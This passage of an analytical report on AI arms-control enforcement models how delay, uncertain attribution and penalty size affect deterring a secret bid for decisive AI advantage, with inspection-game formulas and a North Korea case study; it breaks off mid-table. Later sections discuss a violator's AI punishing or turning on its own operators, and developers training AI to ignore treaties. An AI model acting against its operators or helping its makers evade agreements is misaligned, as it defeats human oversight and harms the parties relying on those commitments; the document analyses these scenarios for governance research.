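In the short scenario, an engineer from the project hands over documents that name its owner, and the parties have already agreed on the penalty, so the total is a little longer than in the Sony case. In the middle scenario, investigators trace the chips and the money through several intermediaries, which takes about as long as the median of the six cases, and then have to persuade a few allies. In the long scenario, the host country refuses to admit inspectors, the evidence points to two of the five suspects, and the parties argue about it for three years, as long as the EU took to respond to NotPetya. Someone who gives more weight to unsolved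 cases could replace the three years with "never".

If detection takes one month in the short case, six in the middle case and 24 in the long case, the total response times are 3 months, 15 months and 5 years. A punisher with the middle response time would act nine months before a violator gained a decisive advantage if the violator needed two years to gain it, but nine months afterward if it needed only six months.

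## Calculating what a delayed threat is worth

A bid for decisive advantage can be worth making if the violator expects more gain than loss, even if it isn't sure of winning before punishment arrives. The middle estimates leave the punisher nine months to spare, but the project might finish early or the investigation might take longer than expected. A government that wants the advantage badly enough might accept those odds even if punishment will probably come first.

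### The chance of punishment in time

Let V be the value of a decisive advantage to the violator and S the cost of the penalty, measured in the same units. (Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) If p is the chance that punishment comes before the advantage, violating brings an expected gain of (1 − p)V and an expected loss of pS. It pays if

p < V / (V + S)

If the penalty is as large as the prize, the punisher needs more than a 50% chance of acting in time to deter the bid. A penalty three times the prize lowers that threshold to 25%, while a penalty worth a tenth of the prize raises it to 91%.

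The rule is a standard result for inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party that might cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, apply it to a night watchman on a 12-hour shift. A thief needs 15 minutes to steal something, so the shift contains 48 chances to steal. If the penalty is three times the gain, the watchman has to cover a quarter of those chances by making 12 rounds a night at times the thief can't predict. If he overlooks half the thieves he passes, he needs 24 rounds. If he overlooks three-quarters of them, even patrolling all night is not enough.

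The 15 minutes are an example of a critical time, which *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines as the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation and still meet an agreement's objectives. For a secret AI project, the critical time is the time the project needs to gain a decisive advantage minus the time needed for everything after detection. If those later stages take nine months and the project needs two years, inspectors have 15 months to find it. If the project needs only six months, they would have to find it three months before it started.

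More inspections don't always help, because inspectors sometimes accuse honest parties. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, the penalty for a violation equals the gain from a successful one, inspectors miss one violation in sixteen, and a quarter of their visits to an honest party end in a false alarm. Each false alarm harms that party by about a twentieth of what it would gain from a successful violation. By their formula, 33 inspections are enough to deter a violation over 50 periods, compared with 27 if there were no false alarms. Over 120 periods, no number of inspections is enough. False alarms continue to harm a party for as long as it stays honest, and in this model it can avoid all later false alarms by committing a violation in the first period.

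### What delay takes away from a penalty

Delay makes a penalty matter less to the violator and may also put the violator out of reach. If both effects work at constant rates, a penalty S that arrives after a response time of L years is worth

S × e^(−(r + m)L)

Here r is the yearly rate at which the violator discounts the future, and m is the rate at which a decisive advantage arrives. If the advantage takes two years on average, m is 0.5 per year.

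With r at 5% a year and a response time of two years, time preference alone removes about 10% of the penalty's value. If we also count the chance that the violator gains a decisive advantage before the penalty arrives, only a third of the value remains. Lawmakers could offset the first loss by raising the penalty by about a tenth, but to offset both they would have to triple it. Tripling it still doesn't account for the prize the violator wins whenever the penalty comes too late.

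A constant rate means that the advantage is as likely to arrive in the first month as in the twentieth, if it has not arrived by then. This is unrealistic for a project that has to complete several steps. The following table gives the chance that a violator still lacks a decisive advantage when punishment arrives, for three projects that each take two years on average:

| Response time | Constant rate | Four steps averaging six months each | Exactly two years |
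|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 15 months | 54% | 76% | 100% |
| 5 years | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The calculations below use a constant rate because it keeps the formulas short, but this probably understates how reliable fast punishment is and overstates how reliable slow punishment is.

### Experiments on delayed punishment

The formula assumes that delay weakens a threat even if the offender can't escape. Experiments support this assumption less than one might expect. In 2001 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Greg Pogarsky published a survey experiment in which university students considered driving home after drinking. The students were less willing to drive when punishment was more likely and, to a smaller extent, when it was more severe. Delaying the punishment made no clear difference.

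Twenty years later, Johannes Buckenmaier and three colleagues reported a controlled experiment that separately varied when participants learned whether they would be punished and when the punishment took effect. Punishment deterred better with no delay, or with the longest delay of both kinds, than with anything in between. One possible explanation is that people dislike waiting for a possible punishment, so a long wait adds to the penalty.

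These results apply to r but not to m, because nobody in either study could use the delay to become unpunishable. If m is 0.5, a two-year delay would remove about 60% of the penalty's value even for a violator who dreaded waiting so much that r was −5% a year.

It is also doubtful how far the findings about r apply to states, since institutions don't feel dread, even if individual leaders might. Unlike students in an experiment, leaders can also leave office before a penalty arrives. If a leader cares only about penalties that arrive during their own term, and has a 20% chance of losing office each year, a two-year delay reduces the expected penalty by 36%, even before accounting for AI. The experiments are therefore a reason not to put much weight on any particular value of r, which turns out to matter very little anyway.

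### The longest response time that still deters

To find out how slow a response can be, one has to count what the violator gains while it waits. Let g be its yearly gain before victory, such as profits from better AI systems, minus the cost of the project. In each year that the project runs, the violator also has a chance of about m of winning V. Its expected gain therefore builds up at a rate of g + mV a year. Adding this up until punishment arrives, and allowing for discounting and for the chance that the race is already over, gives a total of

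(g + mV) × (1 − e^(−(r + m)L)) / (r + m)

The threat deters as long as this is less than the value of the delayed penalty, S × e^(−(r + m)L). The two are equal at the longest response time that still deters:

L* = ln(1 + (r + m)S / (g + mV)) / (r + m)

With r = 0.05, m = 0.5 and g = 0, the results are:

| Value of victory | Longest response time that deters |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the penalty | 4.5 years |
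| Equal to the penalty | 1.35 years, or 16 months |
| 10 times the penalty | 10 weeks |
| 100 times the penalty | 1 week |

The middle response time of 15 months is therefore just short enough if the violator values victory no more than it fears the penalty. That assumption may be optimistic. Suppose sanctions would cost a country 5% of its national income for two years, or a tenth of one year's income in total. A government that would give up a full year's income for a decisive advantage values victory at ten times the penalty. The punisher would then have ten weeks to respond, so even the short response time of three months would be too long.

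The gain before victory matters less. If g is a tenth of the penalty each year, L* falls from 16 to 14 months when victory and penalty are equal, and by only a day or two when victory is worth ten times as much. A secret project may well lose money at first, which would make g negative and give the punisher slightly longer.

When the prize is much larger than the penalty, the formula is close to

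L* ≈ S / (g + mV)

The longest delay at which a penalty still deters is the penalty divided by the violator's gain per unit of time. Avenhaus and Krieger derive the same ratio for a violator who is certain to be caught eventually but profits until then. A factory that saves $2 million a month by dumping waste, and expects a $12 million fine, will comply only if it expects inspectors to catch it within six months.

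They also calculate how much a surprise visit helps. Inspectors check a plant thoroughly at the end of each year and can make one extra visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Without the extra visit, a violator who starts in January has twelve months before being caught. If the inspectors choose among the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the violator has at most five and a half months on average, whenever it starts. A fine then only needs to exceed five and a half months' profit to deter it. Most of this improvement comes from the extra visit itself rather than its unpredictability, since a visit always made at mid-year would leave the violator six months.

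### When the response time is unpredictable

So far the violator has known exactly when punishment would come. In practice an informant might talk in the first week or never. The simplest way to include this is to let punishment arrive at a constant rate of k a year, so that the average response time is 1/k. The violator then expects to gain g + mV and lose kS for each year the project runs, so the threat deters if

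kS > g + mV

With no gain before victory, this becomes kS > mV. The discount rate r drops out because discounting reduces the prize and the penalty by the same proportion. The condition agrees with the rule for p, since the chance that punishment arrives first is k / (k + m).

Written in terms of averages, the condition is

S / V > average response time / average time to advantage

If the response takes 15 months on average and the violator needs an average of two years to win, the penalty must be worth at least 63% of the prize. If the response always takes exactly 15 months, the penalty must be worth 90%. Unpredictable punishment deters better because some of it comes early, when the violator has had little time to win. A violator who knows that no government acts in under a year can count on a year without punishment.

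Only part of the response is likely to be this unpredictable. Inspectors can discover a project at any time, but attribution, decision and execution then take at least some months. Parshall's inspection plan implies about a 12% chance each month of discovering a project with 131 sites. If punishment followed at once, k would be about 1.5 a year, and a penalty worth a third of the prize would deter a violator who expects to need two years. If the later stages add nine months, the penalty has to be worth nearly as much as the prize. Cutting those nine months could therefore strengthen deterrence more than finding the project faster.

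### Results for the three estimates

The table applies the formulas to the estimates from the previous sections. It shows how large the penalty must be as a multiple of the value of victory, with r = 0.05 and g = 0. The first number in each cell applies if the response takes exactly the time shown, and the second applies if punishment arrives at a constant rate, with the time shown as the average delay.

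| Response time | Advantage in 6 months on average | In 2 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| 15 months | 12 / 2.5 | 0.90 / 0.63 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| 5 years | 28,000 / 10 | 13 / 2.5 | 0.74 / 0.50 |

A penalty as large as the prize deters in six of the nine cases, but a penalty worth a tenth of the prize deters in only one, where the punisher acts within three months and the advantage takes ten years to achieve. How much the violator values victory therefore matters about as much as the timing, and outsiders can't measure that value with satellites.

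For a realistic response, with unpredictable detection followed by fixed delays, the required penalty falls between the two numbers. If detection takes six months on average and the remaining stages always take nine, the required penalty is 0.84 times the prize when the advantage is two years away, and about 8 times the prize when it is six months away.

The required penalty also depends on the assumption about m. If the violator has to complete four equal steps and the response takes exactly 15 months, the penalty falls from 0.90 times the prize to about a third of it when the advantage takes two years, but rises from 12 times the prize to nearly 100 times when the advantage takes six months. Deterrence then looks more hopeful in the two-year case than the table suggests, and close to hopeless in the six-month case.

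Some combinations of project length and response time are also less likely than others. A violator with more chips can expect an advantage sooner, but inspectors can usually expect to find the violation sooner too. A five-year response to a six-month project is therefore unlikely if the project needs a lot of hidden hardware. It is more plausible if a company diverts part of a registered data centre and then disputes the evidence for years, because a faster project doesn't speed up attribution or the decision on how to respond.

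### When no penalty is large enough

The required penalty can exceed anything the punisher is able to impose. A state has only so much trade to lose, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The value of the prize, V, has no such limit, especially for a government that believes a rival will otherwise win, because V then includes avoiding its own defeat.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, accepts that the possible gain from breaking an AI agreement is tremendous, and proposes that states publicly agree in advance to punish a violator more than in proportion to the advantage gained. The rule for p supports this, because a penalty equal to the prize is too small whenever the chance of acting in time is below one half. But increasing the penalty helps only if there is some chance of imposing it.

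Manheim's unusual answer to that problem is for the agreement to also specify how any future superintelligence should respond to the violation that created it. If the violator's own AI system would carry out the punishment, the violator could no longer escape it by winning the race. However, the violator chooses how to train the system and would have a strong incentive to train it to ignore the agreement. The proposal might still worry a violator that was unsure of its control over the system, but a confident one seems to have little reason to take it into account.

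Another limit is the chance that nobody ever identifies the culprit. For any pattern of delays, let φ be the average share of the penalty's value that survives, counting zero for cases that end without punishment. With g = 0, the penalty must satisfy

S / V > [m / (r + m)] × (1 − φ) / φ

In the realistic middle case, φ is 52% if every investigation succeeds. If six out of ten investigations never succeed, φ falls to 21% and the required penalty rises from 0.84 to 3.5 times the prize. As φ approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit. φ reaches zero when the violator knows the date of its victory and the punisher can't act before then.

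A threat can also stop deterring a party partway through a project. *Recursive inspection games* extends the usual models by letting the reward for a violation change from one stage to the next. In its example, someone steals nuclear material in several batches, and the last theft may be worth the most because it completes the bomb. Similarly, a project that has finished three of four six-month steps needs only six more months on average. If a party finished those steps legally, before an agreement came into force, the first column of the table applies from its first day of cheating. With a 15-month response, the penalty needed to deter it is 12 times the prize instead of 0.90 times.

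### Punishment in a continuing relationship

States deal with each other repeatedly, so a cheater risks losing the benefits of future cooperation as well as being punished. Economists model this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same kind of choice in every period. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, cooperation lasts only if the players are patient, they have enough information to base rewards and punishments on what each has done, and the punishments are credible.

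*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) considers players who learn of each other's actions only after an unpredictable delay. If the delay is never longer than K periods, the players can treat the game as K + 1 separate games played in rotation. By the time they return to a given game, they have all the information about its previous round. With monthly periods and a delay of up to two months, for example, they would respond in April to what happened in January, and in May to what happened in February.

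The drawback is that each game comes around less often, so players give less weight to its future rounds. If players value next month at δ times this month, the discount factor within each game is δ^(K + 1). Suppose two parties each get 3 a month by cooperating, a party that cheats gets 5 for one round, and both get 1 after cooperation breaks down. Cooperation then holds if this discount factor is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.99, the parties can tolerate a delay of 67 months, or more than five years.

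Less patient players can't tolerate as much delay. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) gives an example in which delay shrinks the set of possible equilibria for a range of discount factors, although sufficiently patient players can still cooperate.

These results are not reassuring about AI agreements, because cheating on one differs from cheating in the model. The repeated games in the model go on forever, and no player can end them by winning. The threat of losing future cooperation can therefore deter players who are patient enough, despite any fixed delay in punishment. But a violator that has gained a decisive advantage no longer needs its rivals' cooperation.

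According to the formula for L*, patience helps little in that situation. With m = 0.5 and a prize equal to the penalty, lowering r from 5% to zero adds only two weeks to the longest response time that deters. Even if all parties were perfectly patient, a five-year response would be far too slow.

Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that each piece of information carries a date. In one of their examples, friends exchange gifts by post and can read the postmarks. A building full of chips has no equivalent of a postmark. The model allows for information that never arrives, provided this is rare and further conditions hold, but rarity is a strong assumption for a project designed to stay hidden.

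### Whether mutual restraint is rational

Whether a state should restrain itself depends partly on whether it can tell what others are doing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) adds that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. How much the case for mutual restraint depends on this kind of verification depends on what each state thinks it would gain by winning.

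A state that would rather win than have both sides hold back will show restraint only if something deters it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from such a case, a prisoner's dilemma that two countries play once. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, yet the model predicts that the countries will sabotage each other. With no later round, neither can punish the other's sabotage. Restraint becomes rational only if something outside the game, such as a timely penalty, makes cheating unprofitable. Verification that works but takes five years would leave a state in the bottom row of the table.

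Restraint is easier to justify if a state thinks that racing is dangerous even for the winner, for instance because the winner might lose control of its own system. Such a state prefers mutual restraint to victory and has no wish to cheat on a partner that complies, but it will still race if it expects the other side to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Wagman (2026) similarly writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

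How confident a state must be that the other side is complying before it chooses restraint depends on the stakes. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If q is its confidence, restraint is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Restraint is the better choice if q is more than two-thirds.

Detection matters even if nobody imposes a penalty. A state that is only 60% confident that its rival has no secret project would race. If inspectors search long enough to have an even chance of finding such a project and find nothing, the state's confidence rises to 75% and restraint becomes the better choice. If they have searched for only a few weeks, finding nothing raises its confidence very little. Slow detection can therefore start a race between two states that would both prefer to avoid one, before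 either has violated anything.

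## Checking whether punishment would still be possible

The formulas for a delayed threat treat the penalty as fully effective until the violator gains a decisive advantage and useless afterwards. In practice, a violator would escape some punishments long before others, probably starting with the milder ones. Nuclear retaliation, which governments are least willing to carry out, would probably remain possible longest.

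### Which punishments would fail first

The following table matches each punishment to the step towards decisive advantage at which it could stop working:

| Punishment | What would defeat it | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of chip supply | A large enough stock of chips, or a domestic chip industry | Obtaining a capable system |
| Sabotage | Copies of the model at several hidden or hardened sites | Automating AI research |
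| Sanctions | An economy that needs little from abroad, or rivals who need the violator's AI | Turning the result into power |
| Conventional strikes | Deep bunkers and strong air and missile defences | Turning the result into power |
| Nuclear retaliation | The ability to find, disable or intercept nearly every weapon | Neutralising rivals' means of response |

A chip embargo works slowly because the violator keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, while better software doubles the work each chip can do every year. After two years, the violator has 81% of its chips, but they do 3.2 times as much work as the full stock did at the start. An embargo would do more harm to a small project that needs to grow than to a company that has diverted part of a large cluster.

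Sabotage works best before training ends, when destroying one building might end the project. Once the model exists, the violator can copy it within hours, and a saboteur has to find every copy or most of the chips that could run it. Sabotage might still work after that if, as Delaney suggests, a rival inserts malicious code into a training run or merely claims to have done so. The violator would hesitate to trust its AI with weapons until it had ruled out tampering.

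Sanctions depend on trade and on other countries' cooperation. A violator would need years to automate enough industry to do without imports, but it might undermine that cooperation much sooner. If it alone could sell a new cancer drug or a reliable defence against cyberattacks, every country that joined the sanctions would have to go without them.

Whether conventional strikes are possible depends first on whether the violator has nuclear weapons. If it does, bombing its territory risks nuclear war from the first day, however primitive its AI is. The secret training site is in a third country, so striking it might be less dangerous, but that would not destroy a model the owner had already copied elsewhere.

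### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

According to Delaney, disarming a nuclear power would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence. States can air-gap their nuclear command systems, physically separating them from outside networks so that hackers can't reach them remotely. Delaney also considers more speculative attacks, such as miniature drones that set off small explosions to block missile launchers, but thinks they would be unlikely to stop every missile and that dozens of warheads might survive.

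Arithmetic supports this view if each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose a state has 300 separately based weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and there is a 5% chance that none do. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.98% per weapon.

But an attacker can disable many weapons at once by exploiting a single weakness. One submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and often has only one on patrol, so an attacker who located that boat would know where nearly all of them were. A country's weapons may also share a command system, and keeping that system off the internet does not fully protect it. The Stuxnet worm reached the centrifuge controls at Natanz, which were also kept off the internet.

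In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that AI could reveal such weaknesses faster than a state can fix them. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If research became ten times faster, the eleven years of construction would bring as much scientific progress as 110 years at the old pace. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues are also unsure whether any credible modification would protect today's forces against weaknesses AI might find.

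Generous and colleagues use protein structure prediction to show how wrong forecasts can be. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, until the 2070s. But AlphaFold learned from a large public database of known structures, and navies don't publish recordings of their submarines on patrol. Generous and colleagues also list identifying undersea vehicles among the problems where a proposed solution is easy to check. A method for analysing sonar data may be easy to check, but the ocean-wide sensors needed to collect the data are not. In late 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they noted that a country would keep such a breakthrough secret.

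They propose preparing many different ways of striking back, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed. A single discovery would then be less likely to defeat them all. They acknowledge that this approach could also set off an arms race.

Both views may be right, but for different periods. A violator that expects to win in six months has no time to build ocean sensors or missile defences, so it would have to disable its rivals' command systems. If it needs ten years, its rivals have almost enough time to replace their forces, if they know they need to. Retaliation is probably most vulnerable in between, when the violator has had several years to build and its rivals still need most of a decade to rebuild. Secrecy lengthens this period, because the rivals won't start rebuilding until they learn of the project.

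### What a partial advantage leaves in place

Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which leaves a state almost no chance of failing to achieve its aims, from an overwhelming one, which also lets it achieve them with almost no harm to itself. If a state's advantage is decisive but not overwhelming, others can still do it serious harm even though it is almost certain to win. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city in the process.

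A rival can therefore lose most of its nuclear weapons and still deter an attack. If the harm from retaliation would be twenty times what the violator hopes to gain, a 5% chance of retaliation is enough by the earlier rule for p.

The violator still has to believe that its rival would retaliate. A government might launch nuclear weapons to avoid being conquered, but it is very unlikely to do so because a rival trained a forbidden model eighteen months ago. Suppose nuclear retaliation would do the violator a hundred times as much harm as sanctions, but the violator thinks the chance of retaliation for the violation itself is one in a thousand. The expected harm is then only a tenth of what certain sanctions would do. Surviving nuclear forces would thus protect rivals from conquest but do little to enforce the agreement. The violator could keep its AI and press for one concession after another,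 each too small to justify a nuclear war.

### Whether the punisher would still want to act

Even a government that can still punish a violation may decide not to. Iklé's *After Detection—What?* (1961) is mostly about this possibility. As Roberts explains, Iklé expected political and economic sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also doubted that such sanctions would work without military measures, and he had little faith in world opinion because the public soon forgets.

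Merely restoring the old military balance would leave a cheat no worse off, so Iklé preferred punitive measures. The injured state would take the violation as proof of aggressive intentions, give up on negotiated restraint and arm beyond the old balance. That would require a "double sacrifice", because the state would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

Iklé worried that elected governments would avoid this. Ranger (1987), in *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, quotes his warning that they "might experience serious political difficulties in reacting effectively". According to the Hudson Institute's *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up*, Britain, France and the other parties had taken no enforcement action when Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, in open breach of two treaties.

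The double sacrifice would be especially unattractive under an agreement to limit AI. The obvious way to punish a secret training project is for the other parties to resume their own AI development and outspend the violator. If they signed the agreement because they feared losing control of superintelligence, punishing the violator this way would mean doing what they most wanted to prevent. A violator who understood this might expect them to only protest.

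States are also reluctant to punish violations that don't threaten them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's. A bid for decisive advantage threatens everyone, so a coalition against it might be easier to form, at least among governments that believe the bid could succeed. But Roberts found few serious violators that had returned to compliance without a change of regime.

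### The commitment problem

A violator close to success has a reason to promise that it will treat its rivals well, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), shows that this problem can cause a war even between states that understand each other's strength and motives perfectly and would both prefer a settlement. The declining state attacks while it still can, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the peace terms that a stronger rival could demand.

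Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the change in power has to be. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d the share of whatever the two sides are competing for that a war would destroy. If both care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Suppose the violator has a 50% chance of winning a war today and will have a 90% chance once its project succeeds. Suppose also that war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. The violator's rival can expect 40% of the total by fighting now (half of the remaining 80%). After success, the violator could expect 72% by fighting (90% of 80%), so it can't credibly promise its rival more than the other 28%. The rival therefore does better by fighting now.

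If the rival waits until the project has succeeded, a war is worth only 8% to it, and it should accept any better offer. A government that would have fought for 40% might now settle for 10%. The violator can foresee this, so a threat to punish it after it wins is hard to believe.

A more destructive war changes the result. If the war would destroy half of what is at stake, fighting now is worth 25% to the rival, while the violator can credibly promise the rival up to 55% later. No increase in power would then make an early attack inevitable. The danger of nuclear war therefore protects the violator's project from attack while it is still weak.

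Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later instead of giving in, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to attack early. A treaty that triggers sanctions automatically is a modest attempt to create such a commitment. A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. The great powers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did something similar by letting rivals make territorial gains to match their own. The owner of the secret training project could offer copies of its model to the other parties, but they would have to check that it hadn't kept a better one.

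*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. This requires a rival that sees the shift in power coming. If the secret project stays hidden, nobody attacks it early, and the other parties learn of it only once giving in looks better than fighting. If one of them wrongly suspects a project, it may attack a state that has kept the agreement.

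### North Korea, 2002 to 2006

A punisher can fail to act even when it knows who is responsible, as the case of North Korea shows. In October 2002, American officials told the North Koreans that they knew about a secret uranium enrichment programme. According to the Americans, North Korea admitted to the programme, but it later denied making the admission. The United States and its partners then stopped the fuel oil deliveries they had promised in 1994 in return for a freeze on plutonium production. In December, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

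The IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February, but the Council only expressed concern. Meanwhile, North Korea began separating plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained perhaps 25 kg, or three significant quantities. Talks among six governments began in August 2003. North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and on 9 October 2006 it tested one. Five days later, the Council imposed its first binding sanctions on the country, 45 months after the inspectors had left. A penalty that late would keep only about an eighth of its value against a violator that expects to need two years on average to gain a decisive advantage.

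The punishers still had options. The United States could probably have bombed the reactor and the plutonium plant at any time, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, the American government was preparing to invade Iraq, and China did not want North Korea to collapse. In Powell's terms, the expected damage from a war was large compared with the change in power, because a few crude bombs only added to the deterrent North Korea already had.

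The test also made some governments more willing to bargain. In February 2007, the six governments agreed that North Korea would receive up to a million tonnes of fuel oil, or equivalent aid, if it shut down and disabled its nuclear facilities. The United States also helped release about $25 million of North Korean money frozen at a bank in Macau. The UN sanctions stayed in force and later became much stricter, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

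Pressure may have worked better earlier. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 deal for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental in persuading North Korea's leaders to accept it.

A richer violator would have more trade to lose than North Korea did, and rivals who expected to be dominated would have a stronger reason to act. But North Korea is not the only case of a slow response to an obvious violation. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* also examines Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, an illegal Soviet radar, and Iraq. All four cases involved undisputed violations and lasted for years. However, the institute chose long cases so that it could follow how the two sides responded to each other, so these cases can't show how often punishers act quickly.

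### Punishment by the violator's own AI

Manheim proposes that a successful violator's own AI system might punish it if rivals were unable or unwilling to. He reasons that a system roughly aligned with human values would understand treachery, and that a developer could hardly keep a famous enough agreement out of the training data. The system might then punish its makers or refuse to reward them, and it would probably work out quickly who they were.

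Refusing to reward violators would not deter them much by itself. A violator who expected a 30% chance of refusal would still expect 70% of the prize on average. The system would also have to impose a penalty, and the earlier rule for p then gives the chance of punishment needed to deter.

But the violator would try to secure the system's loyalty, perhaps by filtering its training data, training it to obey orders regardless of treaties, or convincing it that another party had cheated first. Manheim answers that a system with no regard for widely accepted commitments would be untrustworthy, so building one would be disastrous for its makers too. This assumes that a system willing to betray outsiders would also betray the people who run it. Soldiers have often served their government faithfully while helping it break a treaty, and an AI system might do the same.

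Nobody knows how reliably a developer could produce that kind of loyalty in a superintelligence, so the other parties can't count on the system to punish anyone. They might not even want it to, because someone who supports the agreement for fear of losing control of AI has little reason to welcome a system that decides for itself when to turn on its operators.

A more limited version would have AI systems refuse to take part in violations. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their users' instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Delaney similarly suggests that a leading state could require its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that safeguard. This might make the state's promise of restraint more credible, though Delaney expects governments to be reluctant to accept such a constraint.

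Other parties would also want proof that the safeguard worked. According to *Law-Following AI 3*, states will be very reluctant to make an agreement with a party that can't convincingly show that its AI agents will comply. Inspectors might be able to test the agents at a registered data centre, but the owner of the secret training project could train a different system without the safeguard and never show it to them.

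## Deciding how much certainty to wait for

A punisher may still have time to act but not yet be sure who is guilty. Suppose investigators trace some of the secret training project's chips to one of the five suspects and estimate a 50% chance that it is guilty. If the other parties impose sanctions now, they may punish the wrong suspect, but if they wait for proof, the project's owner may gain a decisive advantage first.

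### The threshold for acting

Let B be the benefit of punishing a guilty party in time, C the cost of punishing an innocent one, and P the probability that the suspect is guilty. Punishing brings an expected benefit of P × B and an expected cost of (1 − P) × C. It is better than doing nothing if

P > C / (C + B)

If punishing an innocent party does as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, the punisher needs to be more than 50% sure that the party is guilty. If it does nine times as much harm, the punisher needs to be more than 90% sure.

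Doctors face the same choice when they can't be certain of a diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Before starting chemotherapy, they want to be nearly certain. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) presented realistic cases to 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians. More of them chose to treat when the benefit was large compared with the harm, as the rule predicts. But even though the researchers had told them what the rule recommended, a model that added intuition and regret predicted their choices better than the rule alone. Intuition and regret may also affect government officials' decisions, especially if they would regret one kind of mistake much more than the other.

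The great value of preventing a decisive advantage lowers the threshold for punishment, while the harm from punishing innocent parties raises it. If B were ten times C, the threshold would be 9%, and the parties should punish all five suspects even if each were only 20% likely to be guilty. But C includes the risk that an innocent party might retaliate or leave the agreement, as well as the harm to that party. Punishing innocent parties also weakens deterrence directly. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a party is deterred only by how much cheating raises its chance of punishment. If an honest party faces a 30% chance of punishment and a cheater 70%, only the difference of 40 points discourages cheating.

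### What each month of waiting costs

Suppose that each month investigators clear half of the remaining innocent suspects and never clear a guilty one. The odds of guilt, P / (1 − P), then double every month for any suspect they have not cleared. Starting from a suspicion of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, it takes 3.2 months to reach 90% (9 to 1) and 6.6 months to reach 99% (99 to 1).

Meanwhile the project continues. If the advantage arrives at a constant rate, after six months on average, the chance that punishment is still possible after t months is e^(−t/6). The last two columns of the table show results for 100 such cases, with 50 guilty suspects and 50 innocent ones. They assume that the advantage arrives at the same rate whoever owns the project, and that the punisher can't act against anyone once it has arrived.

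| Certainty required | Months of waiting | Chance that punishment is still possible | Guilty suspects punished | Innocent suspects punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 59% | 29.5 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 33% | 16.6 | 0.2 |

Waiting for 90% certainty spares about 47 innocent suspects and lets about 20 guilty ones escape. Raising the threshold to 99% spares only three more innocent suspects and lets another 13 guilty ones escape, so it is worthwhile only if C is more than about four times B.

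A violator can make the same calculation before it starts. By the earlier rule for p, the penalty must be worth at least 0.7 times the prize if the punisher acts at 90% certainty, and twice the prize if it waits for 99%. Both figures would be higher if they included the time before suspicion reached 50%.

### When to stop waiting

The best moment to act depends on how quickly the evidence improves and how soon the advantage might arrive. Let a be the rate at which investigators clear innocent suspects, and m, as before, the rate at which the advantage arrives. Waiting saves the punisher a × (1 − P) × C per month, because it may clear an innocent suspect. It costs m × [P × B − (1 − P) × C] per month, because the punisher may lose its chance to act. The two are equal when

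P / (1 − P) = (C / B) × (1 + a / m)

In the example, a is ln 2, or 0.69 per month, and m is 1/6 per month, so the punisher should wait until the odds of guilt reach 5.2 times C / B. The first row of the next table gives the result when C equals B, and each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Certainty worth waiting for | Months of waiting | Chance that punishment is still possible |
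|---|---|---|---|
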